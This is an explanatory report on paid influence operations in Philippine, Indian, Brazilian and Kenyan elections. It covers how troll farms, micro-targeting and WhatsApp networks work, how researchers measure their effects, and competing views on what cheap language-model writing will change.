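# Influence operations in Philippine, Indian, Brazilian and Kenyan elections, and what they predict about persuasion by language models

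## How election influence operations work and how they are measured

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift what a public believes or does, usually while hiding who runs or funds it. The best-known cases are foreign, such as Russia's operation in the United States in 2016, but candidates, parties and the firms they hire also target voters in their own countries. Since about 2013, elections in the Philippines, India, Brazil and Kenya have produced some of the best-documented domestic cases. Methods include paying people to comment from fake accounts, tailoring advertising to narrow groups, passing party messages through private chat groups and pushing hashtags onto trending lists.

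Language models, AI systems trained on text that can write, translate and hold a conversation, can now do this kind of writing for very little money. Influence operations in these four countries already had clients, organisers and audiences before the models arrived, so their record is a reasonable place to look for evidence of what will happen next. Its predictive value depends on what investigators could observe, which is often less than headlines about troll armies suggest.

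Influence operations differ from ordinary campaigning because they involve concealment. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, defines them as any effort to influence public debate or decisions that relies at least partly on covert activity. By this definition, a candidate who lies from an official account is still campaigning. An operation can also spread genuine documents, as Russian military intelligence did with the Democratic Party's emails in 2016. Many cases combine open and covert activity, such as a party that runs some chat groups under its own name and disguises others as residents' clubs.

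### From client to audience

The work starts with a client, typically a politician or a party, who hires a strategist. Jonathan Corpus Ong, a media scholar, and a colleague spent a year interviewing twenty people who did this work in the Philippines. In *The Political Trolling Industry in Duterte's Philippines*, Ong reports that the strategists held day jobs at small local advertising and public relations agencies, and used techniques on voters that the industry had first used to sell soft drinks and shampoo. The strategist sets an objective, such as discrediting a news organisation, and recruits people to turn it into slogans, memes, videos and a hashtag.

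Two kinds of account then spread the material. Anonymous influencers run pages with between fifty thousand and two million followers, which post jokes and celebrity news until a campaign "activates" them. Working below them, operators of ordinary-looking fake accounts comment and share to make it look as if many people agree. A troll farm is a group of people paid to post this way for a client, through fake or rented accounts. The message then depends on each platform's systems and on real users to reach an audience.

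This division of labour makes results hard to judge. Workers often do not know the client's overall aim, and they compete with one another for reach. Ong describes a misogynistic meme about a journalist that went viral although the plan had been only to discredit the journalist's employer. An outsider therefore cannot simply infer the client's objective from the posts. Clients judge the work by industry metrics of reach and engagement, which gives everyone in the chain a reason to report large numbers and makes a contractor's own account of its success weak evidence.

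### How a message travels

A new fake account has almost no followers, so its own posts reach almost nobody, and it is more useful for writing replies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a network of probable Chinese origin that posted a TikTok video smearing a Pakistani activist and generated 220 comments to go with it. The video displayed 199 comments in total, so most of the apparent public reaction probably came from the network itself.

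Such comments may also affect how widely a post is shown. On most social platforms, software orders posts by how likely a given user is to watch, like or answer them, and other people's reactions feed into that estimate. Fake reactions are meant to raise the estimate so that more real users see the post, which fails if the platform detects and discounts them. Trending lists can be manipulated in a similar way because they pick out terms whose use is rising fast. A few hundred accounts posting one hashtag in the same minutes can put it before users who follow none of them, but real people still need to pick it up. Nimmo cites a 2017 Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets within minutes and fell back to zero in a couple of hours. A platform effect is a change in what people see or believe that is caused by ranking, trending lists, advertising systems or removal decisions themselves. It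 can make an operation succeed or fail regardless of the quality of its content.

Advertising systems can reach voters without fake accounts. The advertiser chooses an audience by place, age or interest, or uploads a list of phone numbers. The platform then sells each ad slot in an automated auction that factors in how likely the user is to respond. This allows micro-targeting, which means sending different messages to narrow groups of voters chosen from data about them. Two neighbours may see opposite promises from the same candidate and have no easy way to find out.

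Members of private messaging groups pass messages by hand from one group to the next, and there is no feed to manipulate. A message is often more credible because it comes from a neighbour or cousin. In January 2024 an electrician in Mandi, a town in northern India, posted a miscaptioned video of police detaining protesters in a WhatsApp group for odd jobs. Within ten minutes it had reached groups with more than 1,700 residents, according to Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West.

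Outsiders struggle to study such groups because WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender's and recipients' devices can read them. The company cannot scan the text as a social network scans public posts, and there is no public page to search or count. Researchers need access from inside the groups. For its Mandi investigation, Rest of World joined 18 groups within the networks of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's ruling party, and nine other local groups. A party worker said his team oversaw around 400 groups there. WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" tag shows roughly how much a message has been forwarded, but text that users copy and paste carries no tag. Tiplines, which are messaging numbers where people send doubtful content for fact-checkers to assess, cover only what somebody found suspicious enough to send.

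### Four electorates

The label "outside the West" covers countries that differ in how far people trust the news and in how elections and online content are regulated. In surveys for the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, trust in news ran from 28 per cent in the Philippines to 68 per cent in Kenya. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court organises elections, writes campaign rules and judges disputes under them. India tightened its rules on labelling and removing synthetic content in 2026, and platforms that ignore takedown orders risk losing their legal protection for what users post, according to Reuters Institute's *India*. Critics there worry that the government has too much power over speech. In the Philippines, a package of disinformation bills was still before Congress in June 2026, according to Reuters Institute's *Philippines* (2026).

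The Philippines has 117 million people and had roughly 68 million registered voters at the mid-term elections of May 2025. Facebook is the dominant platform, and 72 per cent of survey respondents use it for news, Beltran reports in the *South China Morning Post*. TikTok users now spend about as much time on the app as Facebook users spend on Facebook, an hour and a half a day, according to GMA News' *Filipinos spend nearly equal time on TikTok, Facebook, report shows*. Parties are weak and politicians change them freely, so political families matter more than parties. Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency in 2016 and Ferdinand Marcos Jr. won it in 2022, with Duterte's daughter Sara as vice-president. The two camps have since fallen out. Presidents serve a single six-year term, and the next presidential election is in May 2028.

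India had almost a billion eligible voters at its last general election, which ran from 19 April to 1 June 2024. The BJP, in power since 2014 under Narendra Modi, lost its outright majority in that election and now governs with allies. Its main national rival is the Indian National Congress, and it also faces strong regional parties in many states. The next general election is due in 2029. WhatsApp had some 400 million Indian users in 2024. Newslaundry's *58% news from YouTube, 56% via WhatsApp* (2026) reports a survey in which 58 per cent of respondents used YouTube for news and 56 per cent used WhatsApp. The respondents were mainly English speakers who were already online, in a country with 780 languages, so the survey provides little evidence about rural voters.

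Brazil cleared 158.7 million people to vote in 2026, according to the electoral court's roster, as reported in The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's 2026 electorate*. WhatsApp, Instagram and YouTube are the main social channels for politics. A presidential candidate needs more than half the valid votes to win in the first round. Otherwise, the top two meet in a runoff. In the first round in October 2026, Flávio Bolsonaro of the Liberal Party, a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, led President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party by about 47 per cent to 45. Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.78 per cent to 48.22, according to Xinhua's *Lula re-elected Brazilian president in runoff* (2026). Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for an annulment, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). The next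 presidential vote is in 2030.

Kenya has by far the smallest electorate, with 22.1 million registered voters in 2022. The electoral commission wants about 28.5 million for the next election and had added 2.9 million by 20 August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). *Kenya's most popular social media platforms* (Wanyoike, 2026) reports that Facebook reaches 69.9 per cent of the audience, WhatsApp 56 per cent and TikTok 29.7 per cent. YouTube ranks first for news, at 66 per cent, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *YouTube tops source of news in Kenya as trust in media rises*. Parties form and dissolve around leaders and regional alliances. President William Ruto heads the United Democratic Alliance, and the other large party is the Orange Democratic Movement, which the late Raila Odinga led. Kenyans vote on 10 August 2027, and The Star's *It’s August 10 as poll agency fires starting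 gun for 2027 election* (2026) lists Kalonzo Musyoka, Rigathi Gachagua and Fred Matiang'i among the opposition figures still deciding on a line-up.

### Activity, exposure and effect

Reports on these elections often move from claiming that an operation existed to claiming that voters saw it, and then that it changed their votes, but each claim needs its own evidence. EU DisinfoLab, a research organisation, compared several frameworks for judging impact and found that they used different terms for it, which adds to the confusion.

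Investigators rely on account forensics to show that an operation existed. They look for accounts created in the same week, identical text, shared devices or payments, and profiles that have no friends and only post comments. Meta removes networks on these grounds for what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means accounts working together while misleading others about who they are. This evidence can be very strong, but it covers only what the operators did.

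Measuring exposure, meaning whether and how often a voter encountered a message, requires either a platform's delivery logs or a panel of volunteers who let researchers record what appears on their screens. A platform's audience totals can mislead. Press reports put the potential American audience on Facebook for the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, at up to 126 million people from early 2015 to August 2017. Nimmo accepts this figure as proof that the operation was big but not as a measure of its impact, because it omits other platforms and does not show how often each person encountered the material.

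A persuasion effect is the change in attitude or vote intention that a message causes, measured against a comparison group. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that network maps and platform metrics matter only so far as they help estimate what would have happened without the operation. Suppose 60 per cent of the people in a party's chat groups vote for it, against 45 per cent of everyone else. The messages may have persuaded no one, because volunteers recruit people who already like the party. Random assignment removes this problem because chance alone decides who gets the message.

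Researchers can almost never randomly assign people to see a real operation, so they use one of two substitutes. A survey experiment shows the message to randomly chosen participants, which guarantees attention that real campaigns have to compete for. A deactivation experiment pays randomly chosen people to stop or limit their use of a platform and compares them with people who continue as usual. This tests the platform as people use it in everyday life, but it removes family photos and genuine news along with the propaganda.

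An experiment can measure how much a message persuades its readers, but the message's effect on an election also depends on how many voters read it. A message that switches two in every hundred readers from one candidate to the other would move 0.2 per cent of the vote if a tenth of voters read it and nothing else changed. Lula won by 3.56 points in 2026, so a switch of 1.78 per cent of valid votes to his opponent would have produced a tie. This hypothetical message would have fallen far short of that with a tenth of voters reading it, but would have been enough if every voter had read it.

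### The units of measurement

A change in percentage points is the difference between two percentages. Trust in news in the Philippines fell from 38 per cent to 28 per cent in a year. That is a drop of 10 percentage points, or 26 per cent of the starting figure, and writers who want the drop to look larger use the relative figure.

Studies in which people rate a candidate or a policy tend to report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely the ratings vary. If ratings on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25 and a message raises the average from 50 to 52.5, the effect is 0.1 SD. Researchers can use this unit to compare studies that used different scales. It does not translate directly into votes, because a voter can rate a candidate 2.5 points higher and still choose the opponent.

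Small effects also require large samples to detect. In an evenly split vote, a simple experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point change at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 1,600 for a five-point change. Many studies fall between those sizes, so a finding of "no effect" may rule out a very large shift in votes but not a smaller one that could decide a close race.

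Nimmo considers it impractical to measure changes in opinion during live operations. His Breakout Scale instead measures how far a message has spread beyond the accounts and community where it began.

| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no spread beyond the first community | Iranian Facebook posts on Scotland's 2014 referendum |
| 2 | Spread to new communities on one platform, or posts on several platforms with no spread | A pro-Chinese-government spam network whose only reactions came from its own accounts |
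| 3 | Spread to new communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat the story | An Iranian fake about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group fake |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action follows, or the operation calls for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which senior staff resigned |

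A Philippine case shows how the scoring works. In 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it connected to the marketing company Comm&Sense Inc. The accounts had used ChatGPT to write short comments praising President Marcos and attacking Sara Duterte, and the operation posted thousands of them on TikTok and Facebook. Most of the comments OpenAI found drew no likes, replies or shares, and the rest drew only single-digit numbers. The operation generated several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments under one news report. OpenAI placed it in Category 2 because it used several platforms but there was little sign that real people engaged with its material.

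The category describes an operation's potential, and a high category can overstate its actual effect. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and urged one side to bring firearms, a call that puts the operation in Category 6 under Nimmo's rules. Fewer than a dozen people attended one rally and about 60 attended the other, and nobody was hurt. The scale can also underrate operations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits operations that seek virality but fits poorly those that build relationships one conversation at a time, a method AI makes cheaper. Operations in closed groups can be underrated too. A rumour that spread through a hundred thousand Indian WhatsApp groups but never left the app would be in Category 2, the same category as the Philippine comments that got almost no likes.

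## Four views of what these elections foreshadow

Almost everyone who has studied these elections agrees that paid operations took place. They disagree about what the operations achieved, and therefore about what to expect now that language models can do much of the writing. Some see an early warning, some think the effects were small, some think money and organisation decided who got heard, and some think platform owners held more power than any campaign. A person can hold more than one of these views, and the journalist Maria Ressa comes close to holding two.

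### An early warning

In August 2016, three months after Rodrigo Duterte won the Philippine presidency, Maria Ressa met three Facebook officials in Singapore. Ressa, who runs the Manila news site Rappler and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, had data on a network of 23 fake accounts. Her team calculated that the network could influence up to three million other users. Ressa remembers telling the officials, as a joke, to study the problem because Donald Trump could win the American election. Everyone laughed, but the officials asked for the data again after Trump won.

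Rappler has elsewhere given the number of accounts as 26. Either way, three million is a potential audience and not a measure of exposure.

In a 2018 talk in Germany about protecting elections on the platform, the Facebook executive Katie Harbath called the Philippines "patient zero", the term for the first case in an epidemic, and the phrase stuck. *Curing "Patient Zero"* (2021), a chapter on the Philippine public sphere, recounts that Harbath said of Duterte's victory, "That was the beginning," and then listed the Brexit vote a month later, Trump's nomination and the American general election. Ressa took the remark as an admission by the company, but in the words the chapter quotes, Harbath lists the four events in order and does not say that Facebook decided any of them.

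Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook dismissed in 2020 after nearly three years, gives the most detailed explanation of why manipulation would show up first in Manila. *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021) describes the 7,800-word memo she posted on leaving, which gave evidence that governments in countries such as Azerbaijan and Honduras were using fake accounts on their own publics. The memo also described coordinated activity in India and Ecuador. Zhang's later *Briefing to California Senate Judiciary Committee* describes the Azerbaijani troll farm, whose staff started at nine, stopped for lunch at one, took national holidays off and harassed the opposition with about a million comments a month. Zhang reported the troll farm in August 2019, and two regional teams each replied that it was not their responsibility. Facebook took fourteen months to remove it, in October 2020, and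 it later returned.

Zhang gives an economic explanation, that fake accounts harm other people and the company suffers only if the press notices. But an operation works best when nobody notices it, so the most effective ones embarrass the company least. Nobody outside Facebook has the data to check. Zhang contrasts this with an American case from February 2020, when news reports about a page that looked like Russian interference set off an urgent investigation. A man in North Carolina turned out to be running the page in imitation of a clumsy Russian operation. Facebook was slower to act on real Russian bots active in American politics at the time, though Zhang adds that these had no link to the Russian government and no significant impact. This fits Zhang's view that the company mainly tries to limit bad publicity. After Zhang reported the Honduran network, messages from several teams left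 the impression that "Honduras was simply not a priority", according to Whistleblower Network News.

The complaint from Kenya is similar, though it concerns Twitter, now X. The researcher Odanga Madung writes in *Exporting Disinformation* that outside the West platforms lack "the cultural context, the staff, and the will" to deal with manipulation. While on a Mozilla fellowship, Madung identified 11 hashtag campaigns and linked them to CitizenGO, a conservative group based in Spain. Several of the campaigns opposed two bills on reproductive health and surrogacy, and ten of the 11 reached Twitter's trending section. The company suspended more than 240 accounts, but only after Madung gave it the evidence in February 2022.

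Ressa is a more important source for the claim that manipulation worked than for the claim that platforms allowed it. In an interview with Life in War, she points out that drugs ranked eighth among the public's concerns before Duterte built a campaign on them. "We were among the first to see how information campaigns win elections," she says. She also says that in February 2017 social media accounts began to claim that foreigners owned her own site, Rappler. Duterte repeated the claim in his State of the Nation address in July, and the securities regulator's case against the site followed a week later.

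Both examples have other explanations. A candidate who talks about drugs at every rally can draw attention to the issue without fake accounts. A government that intends to prosecute a news site may well plan the online attacks and the prosecution together, in which case the posts were part of the repression rather than its cause.

Ressa expects language models to remove the remaining expense of such operations. She told reporters on 1 July 2026 that generative AI runs on the "same playbook", only "faster, cheaper, more personalized", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. She was presenting the first report of a UN scientific panel on AI, which she co-chairs with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Three years earlier, *Releasing AI into the wild 'like open-sourcing the Manhattan Project'* (Dancel, 2023) reported her warning that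 social media weaponised fear, anger and hate, whereas chatbots would end up "weaponising intimacy". She therefore predicts more operations of the familiar kind, and a new kind in which chatbots talk to voters one at a time. Zhang's reasoning also implies that more fake comments will survive if they become cheaper while platforms still have little reason to look for them.

The UN panel's report describes a slower process, in which AI contributes to "a gradual erosion of information integrity", according to the passages in The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust*. The report also asserts that deepfakes have heavily influenced some elections, which the sceptics dispute.

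### Small effects

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study communication and cognition, argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, came to a similar conclusion about AI in elections. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) disagrees with both groups. It summarises them as arguing that technical obstacles, including the difficulty of distributing content, hold back AI fakes, and that the fakes that do circulate have little impact because demand for misinformation is already saturated.

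Saturation here means that people who want stories flattering their own side already have more than they can read. A tenfold increase in political videos would not lengthen the hour and a half that a Filipino TikTok user spends on the app each day. Each new video they watch replaces another, quite possibly one with the same message.

Better fakes also add little if crude ones already deceive people. Kapoor and Narayanan point to cheapfakes, which mislead through simple editing or a false caption. The electrician in Mandi misled his neighbours on WhatsApp without AI, using a real video with the wrong description.

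Most voters already have a party or family loyalty, opinions about prices and crime, and a general distrust of politicians before a campaign message reaches them. They accept what fits and ignore the rest. Sta. Ana (2022), in *Read 'Architects of Networked Disinformation'*, recalls asking a class of Philippine students why voters fall for disinformation, and one answered that what reaches voters "is aligned with their beliefs". On this reading, Duterte's operators found an audience that was already angry and told it what it wanted to hear. They may have intensified that anger without deciding the election.

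Sceptics can also point out that some of the alarm has rested on thin evidence. Just before the 2022 Philippine election, the Asia Centre, a research institute, predicted that disinformation would be the winner. Sta. Ana notes that it had relied on two online polls and speakers' remarks at a press-freedom event. Before the 2024 elections, many commentators forecast a flood of deepfakes. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 37 people in India that June, including consultants, influencers and fact-checkers, and 35 in Taiwan, and heard of far fewer deceptive fakes than their interviewees had expected. "Basically everybody thought deepfakes were going to have this scorched earth future," the technology reporter Nilesh Christopher told them, but Indian campaigns had mostly used the technology to contact voters and make political jokes.

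On this view, language models will add to political content, and much of what they add will be bad, but few people will change their vote because of it.

Resting this view on the experience of 2024 has two problems. First, Daepp and colleagues attribute the shortage of deepfakes to Indian creators' fear of defamation suits and arrest, and to well-known creators' fear of losing clients, rather than to saturated demand. Anonymous troll accounts have much less to lose, so these fears may not restrain them. Second, some creators had no need to deceive anyone, and a count of deceptive fakes misses this kind of persuasion. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, described making an AI image of a candidate deliberately cartoonish, because people who understand the story "do not care whether the image is real".

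The other difficulty with the saturation argument is that it applies to posts competing for attention, and chatbot replies don't face that competition. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is already paying attention to it, whatever effect the reply has on their opinions.

### Organisation and money

Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes, who interviewed the people running Philippine troll campaigns, wrote in Rappler, Ressa's own site, that "the real chief architects of disinformation wear respectable faces" as leaders of the advertising and public relations industry. They argued that the public had focused on a few notorious pro-Duterte bloggers and missed the executives who planned and sold the work.

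Ong lists Ressa's 2016 reporting among the "moral panic" accounts that blame technology, foreigners or unusually wicked politicians. Ong and Cabañes instead describe a trade with clients in every party, contractors on short projects, and underpaid creative workers for whom trolling is a sideline that pays too well to refuse. Earlier reports had named only Duterte's party as an employer of fake accounts. By the 2025 mid-term elections, politicians on all sides had set up operations, according to the Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines*. It also cites an Oxford Internet Institute estimate that Duterte's 2016 social media campaign cost 200,000 dollars. Any serious presidential candidate could afford that, so if the estimate is right, the tools alone cannot explain why Duterte won and the others lost.

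Ong and Cabañes therefore want politicians to disclose what they spend on digital campaigning, as they already must for television and radio, and they want the advertising industry to police its members. They think fact-checking comes too late because it catches content after someone has paid for it. Ressa has moved some way toward this view. At the July 2026 briefing she said that "better policy targets systems, not outputs", though she meant the platforms' systems rather than the agencies'.

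In India the most important organisation is a political party, the BJP. Kiran Garimella, a computer scientist who collects viral messages from village WhatsApp groups, thinks the party's existing network leaves it with little need for generative AI. Daepp and colleagues describe a "grey market for distribution", in which campaigns get round platform limits by hiring influencers, paying for posts on pages with ready-made audiences, or messaging voters directly. Operators in this market still paid people to post, because labour was cheap, and used ChatGPT to vary the captions so that the posts would not look like copies. Shrivastav, who comes from northern India, also added AI to an existing team. His local staff translated their reports with ChatGPT, which let him work in states whose languages he did not speak.

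The Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola makes the related argument in *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics* (2018) that the political system's older habits of ethnic mobilisation and patronage shaped how people used online platforms.

If this is right, language models will mostly help whoever already has clients, staff and groups to post in. Garimella allows that AI might instead give new entrants an edge, since an established party can already produce all the content it needs. But a newcomer who used a language model to write content would still lack groups to post it in.

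Interviews with troll-campaign staff are good evidence of how the campaigns operate and who pays for them, but they provide little evidence about the effect on votes. Continued demand shows that customers believe the campaigns work, but politicians sometimes spend money on things that don't. The organisational account is therefore compatible with large effects or none.

### Control of the channel

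Ong, Simon and Zhang disagree about much, but all treat campaigns as the persuaders and platforms as the place where persuasion happens. During Brazil's 2026 election, a different worry took hold, that a platform might itself be biased. In an opinion article published two days before the runoff, *In Brazil's Runoff, Lula Faces Bolsonaro, Trump—and Big Tech*, Arnaudo (2026) reports that CTRL+Z, a non-profit that scrutinises technology companies, had joined the rights groups Article 19, Conectas and Sleeping Giants Brasil in calling for an investigation of Meta for systematic bias. Lula's campaign accused the company of "illegally practicing algorithmic selectivity", and Meta called the allegations false.

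Whatever the facts of that dispute, it rests on the premise that a company that ranks posts and suspends accounts can change what millions of voters see without writing anything or persuading anyone. A troll farm has to buy its reach one account at a time, and the platform can take that reach away. When the Superior Electoral Court asked Meta to respond to the campaign's complaint, it treated the company's handling of candidates as a matter for election oversight, much as it would treat a broadcaster's.

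The Brazilian groups objected to too much intervention, unlike Zhang or the Filipinos who, according to BuzzFeed News, have compared Facebook to an absentee landlord. Brazilian rules in force since July 2026 make platforms liable for illegal content that they leave up after notice, and in October prosecutors sought fines of 500,000 reais a day for each account taken offline. The difference matters for policy because a company can break the law by removing too little or too much, and it has only the few weeks of a campaign to decide what to remove.

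Chatbots would concentrate the power further. Even a skewed feed shows posts by many authors, but a chatbot gives a single answer, and its owner chooses its training, its sources and its rules for talking about candidates. At the July briefing Bengio warned that if AI keeps advancing quickly, the ability to influence public opinion could become "a tool of domination" for those who have it. Ressa is close to this view too. In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026), she said developing countries had cared so much about the panel's independence because they have long relied on technology that others built and that they can neither examine nor control.

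In a recent American case, the channel spread a falsehood without its owners intending it. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which links the video to Russia. The article argues that a chatbot's repetition gives a falsehood more credibility than any social media post could. If so, owning the channel does not guarantee control of it, and an outsider who learns which sources a chatbot draws on can borrow some of the owner's authority.

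CTRL+Z based its case against Meta on user reports, which weakens it because users who suspect bias are the most likely to send them. Showing that Meta treated left-wing posts worse would require comparing them with similar right-wing posts, and Meta holds the data for that. A court or government that can order a platform to remove or restore posts also has power over speech, and critics of India's takedown rules worry about that power.

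### Countries as laboratories

People who see a warning in these elections often use the language of experiments. In her 2021 *Nobel Lecture*, Ressa said that people in the Philippines, Myanmar, India and elsewhere were being "experimented on in real time". The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, reporting on an event with Ressa, called the Philippines a "guinea pig". Madung suggested that Kenya might be a "petri dish" in which CitizenGO tried out messages for the rest of Africa.

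An experiment needs someone to run it, and CitizenGO, a foreign group with plans for a whole continent, fits that description reasonably well. The Philippine campaigns of 2016 do not fit, because local agencies ran them for local politicians who wanted to win a local election. Ressa wrote in 2018 that the campaign's use of social media had always seemed homegrown to her and that much of the anger in it was justified. She thought the attacks that began in July 2016, alongside the drug war, had come from somewhere else.

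The label "patient zero" has a similar problem. *Curing "Patient Zero"* accepts that it exposes something real about digital campaigning, but objects that it hides a "longer history of inequalities in economic and political power". Ong also argues that the illness is older than Duterte, and mentions the serial callers who worked Kenyan and Ugandan radio talk shows before there were influencers. Calling Duterte's voters infected or brainwashed also avoids the question of what they wanted. In a passage that Sta. Ana quotes, Ong and Cabañes write that critics of online abuse overlooked "the very real discontent" of his supporters, who were rejecting a polite, oligarchic politics that had done nothing for them.

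The metaphor also implies that each result caused the next. Bloomberg's *Bongbong Marcos Win Will Mean More Disinformation* reports that on the morning of the 2022 Philippine vote, Ressa described her country as the "first domino to fall", ahead of Brexit, Trump and Bolsonaro. But Britain's vote in June 2016 did not depend on anything that happened in Manila that May. The sequence is more than a coincidence of dates only if the same consultants, techniques or platform rules were at work in each country. The platform is the most likely common factor, since all these countries used Facebook.

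The objection is serious for anyone who expects a Philippine result to recur elsewhere. In 2024, with similar AI tools available in both places, Daepp and colleagues found Indian creators openly promoting their own candidates, while Taiwan's fact-checkers and officials worried about large amounts of covert content from abroad. The objection is weaker against claims about how a company or a trade behaves. Facebook's reasons for ignoring Honduras did not depend on what Hondurans thought of their government, and a marketing agency can sell the same service to a different client.

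### Where the views part

Ressa's forecast depends on whether the cost of writers was limiting influence operations. If it was, cheap text removes that limit. The strategists whom Ong and Cabañes met preferred people to automated accounts for a reason other than cost. One of them said that bots "can't inspire engagement". That was fair in 2018, when bots could not joke in the local slang, though a language model may now be able to. But where people will post for very little pay, as in India, replacing them would not save much.

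**Whether targeting works.** The Nobel lecture describes micro-targeting as "engineered to structurally undermine human will". Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that personalised messages are much more persuasive than a good general one. Indian campaigns have already matched videos to their audience's caste and occupation, and language models make such tailoring almost free. The lower cost is an important change only if tailoring makes messages much more persuasive.

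Garimella thinks **distribution matters more than content**, and the Brazilian groups would agree, though he has a party's network in mind and they have a company's. Language models produce content, so they should be of modest value where the main difficulty is reaching an audience. But content can also help with distribution. An influencer in India told Daepp and colleagues that varied captions helped a hashtag trend, because fact-checkers notice repetition.

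Ressa says that information campaigns win elections, while the sceptics say that they rarely change minds. Ong's research does not settle the question. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. Silencing a journalist or putting drugs at the top of the political agenda can matter a great deal without showing up as a persuasion effect in an experiment.

**Whether moderation changes outcomes**

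Zhang wanted Facebook to act faster, yet the Azerbaijani operation returned after its removal. Ong and Cabañes think takedowns leave the business intact, and a firm with clients will buy new accounts. The Brazilian complaint suggests that moderation may change outcomes for the worse. Takedown counts cannot settle this disagreement, because they measure what a platform removed, not what voters would otherwise have seen or believed.

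It is unclear whether persuasion measured in the laboratory carries over to ordinary life, because experiments with chatbots, like other survey experiments, guarantee the participants' attention. Ressa's fear about intimacy depends on people willingly having such conversations with a chatbot they have come to trust. The small-effects argument depends on most people not bothering, or seeking only confirmation of what they already believe. If many people do bring their political questions to chatbots, the companies that own the chatbots will matter more than the campaigns trying to imitate them.

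## Was labour the limit? Paid trolling in the Philippines

Ressa expects influence operations to multiply because a language model can replace paid writers. The Philippines is a good place to test this, since its trolling trade relied on human writers for years before ChatGPT. If wages limited the trade, clients should have struggled to find or afford enough writers, and operations that use language models should now reach voters whom older operations could not.

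### Who did the work, and what they earned

Ong and Cabañes began the research for *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018) suspecting that Filipinos were doing political piecework in "digital sweatshops", perhaps for foreign clients. They found a domestic trade instead. Between December 2016 and December 2017 they interviewed six strategists, five anonymous influencers and nine operators of fake accounts. They also watched more than 20 Facebook groups, pages and Twitter accounts, some for Duterte and some against him. A few interviewees shared their passwords, so the researchers could compare what people said with what their accounts had posted. The researchers began with personal contacts in advertising, who introduced them to others, so the sample probably leans towards agency work. Interviewees also kept quiet about how politicians financed the campaigns.

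The strategist at the top manages the budget and reports directly to the politician. For a more elaborate fake account, the strategist also writes a "brand bible" describing the invented person's background, habits and political views. The study doesn't list fees, but a creative director whom the researchers call Dom described political consulting as her most lucrative sideline. Strategists also enjoyed the thrill of the job, which they compared to a video game or a television drama. One of them, Grace, won a client by telling him to go online at six in the evening and watch her influencers make a hashtag trend worldwide.

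Influencers whose posts get the most likes and retweets earn more, and the best performers may also win a new iPhone or a meeting with a celebrity. Most have day jobs in fields such as programming or marketing and want the extra income, but they work much harder for a politician they admire. Georgina, who manages a team of influencers, said that real fans produced 30 to 50 posts a day while the others produced about five.

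The operators below them post prepared text on a schedule, and freelancers get a day rate for meeting a quota. But most operators in the study were junior staff in politicians' own offices who received no extra pay. Risa, a recent graduate working for a mayoral candidate in Metro Manila, hated the work. Her fake account had 20 friends, while colleagues attracted 500 with bikini photographs, and the researchers suspected she had sabotaged the account.

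A language model would not save Risa's employer any wages, because the office already got the comments for free. But it could replace unwilling or careless workers. Dom had created a "bikini troll", whose persona was a well-educated young woman, and left others to run the account around the clock. One of them captioned a beach photograph "I'm so relax". A current language model given the brand bible as instructions would be unlikely to make that mistake.

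Press reports of trolls' pay rely on insiders, who may exaggerate. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that consultants paid students and recent graduates up to 1,000 dollars a month to run several fake pages each. In GMA News' *PHL online troll earns between P30,000-P70,000 a month, leader bares*, a troll leader called Don puts entry-level pay at 30,000 pesos a month and senior pay at 50,000 to 70,000. He also says a well-known influencer could charge 30,000 pesos for a single post, as much as a new troll earned in a month. If clients really paid both prices, they valued access to an audience far more than the writing.

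### Four ways to organise it

After the 2019 mid-term elections, Ong and Cabañes (2019) sorted paid trolling into four work models in *Politics and Profit in the Fake News Factory*. They observed three directly and took the fourth, the state-sponsored model, from press investigations. A single campaign can combine several models.

| Model | Who directs it | Who pays | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
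| In-house staff | A politician's chief of staff | The public, if the politician holds office; otherwise the candidate and donors | Office staff, sometimes without extra pay |
| Advertising and public relations | An outside strategist hired for the project | A politician, party or donor | Influencers and fake-account operators |
| Clickbait | A company in search of web traffic | Advertising systems run by Google, Facebook and YouTube | Researchers, writers and page managers |
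| State-sponsored | The government's head of communications | The public | A lead strategist and writers, with help from partisan commentators and fans |

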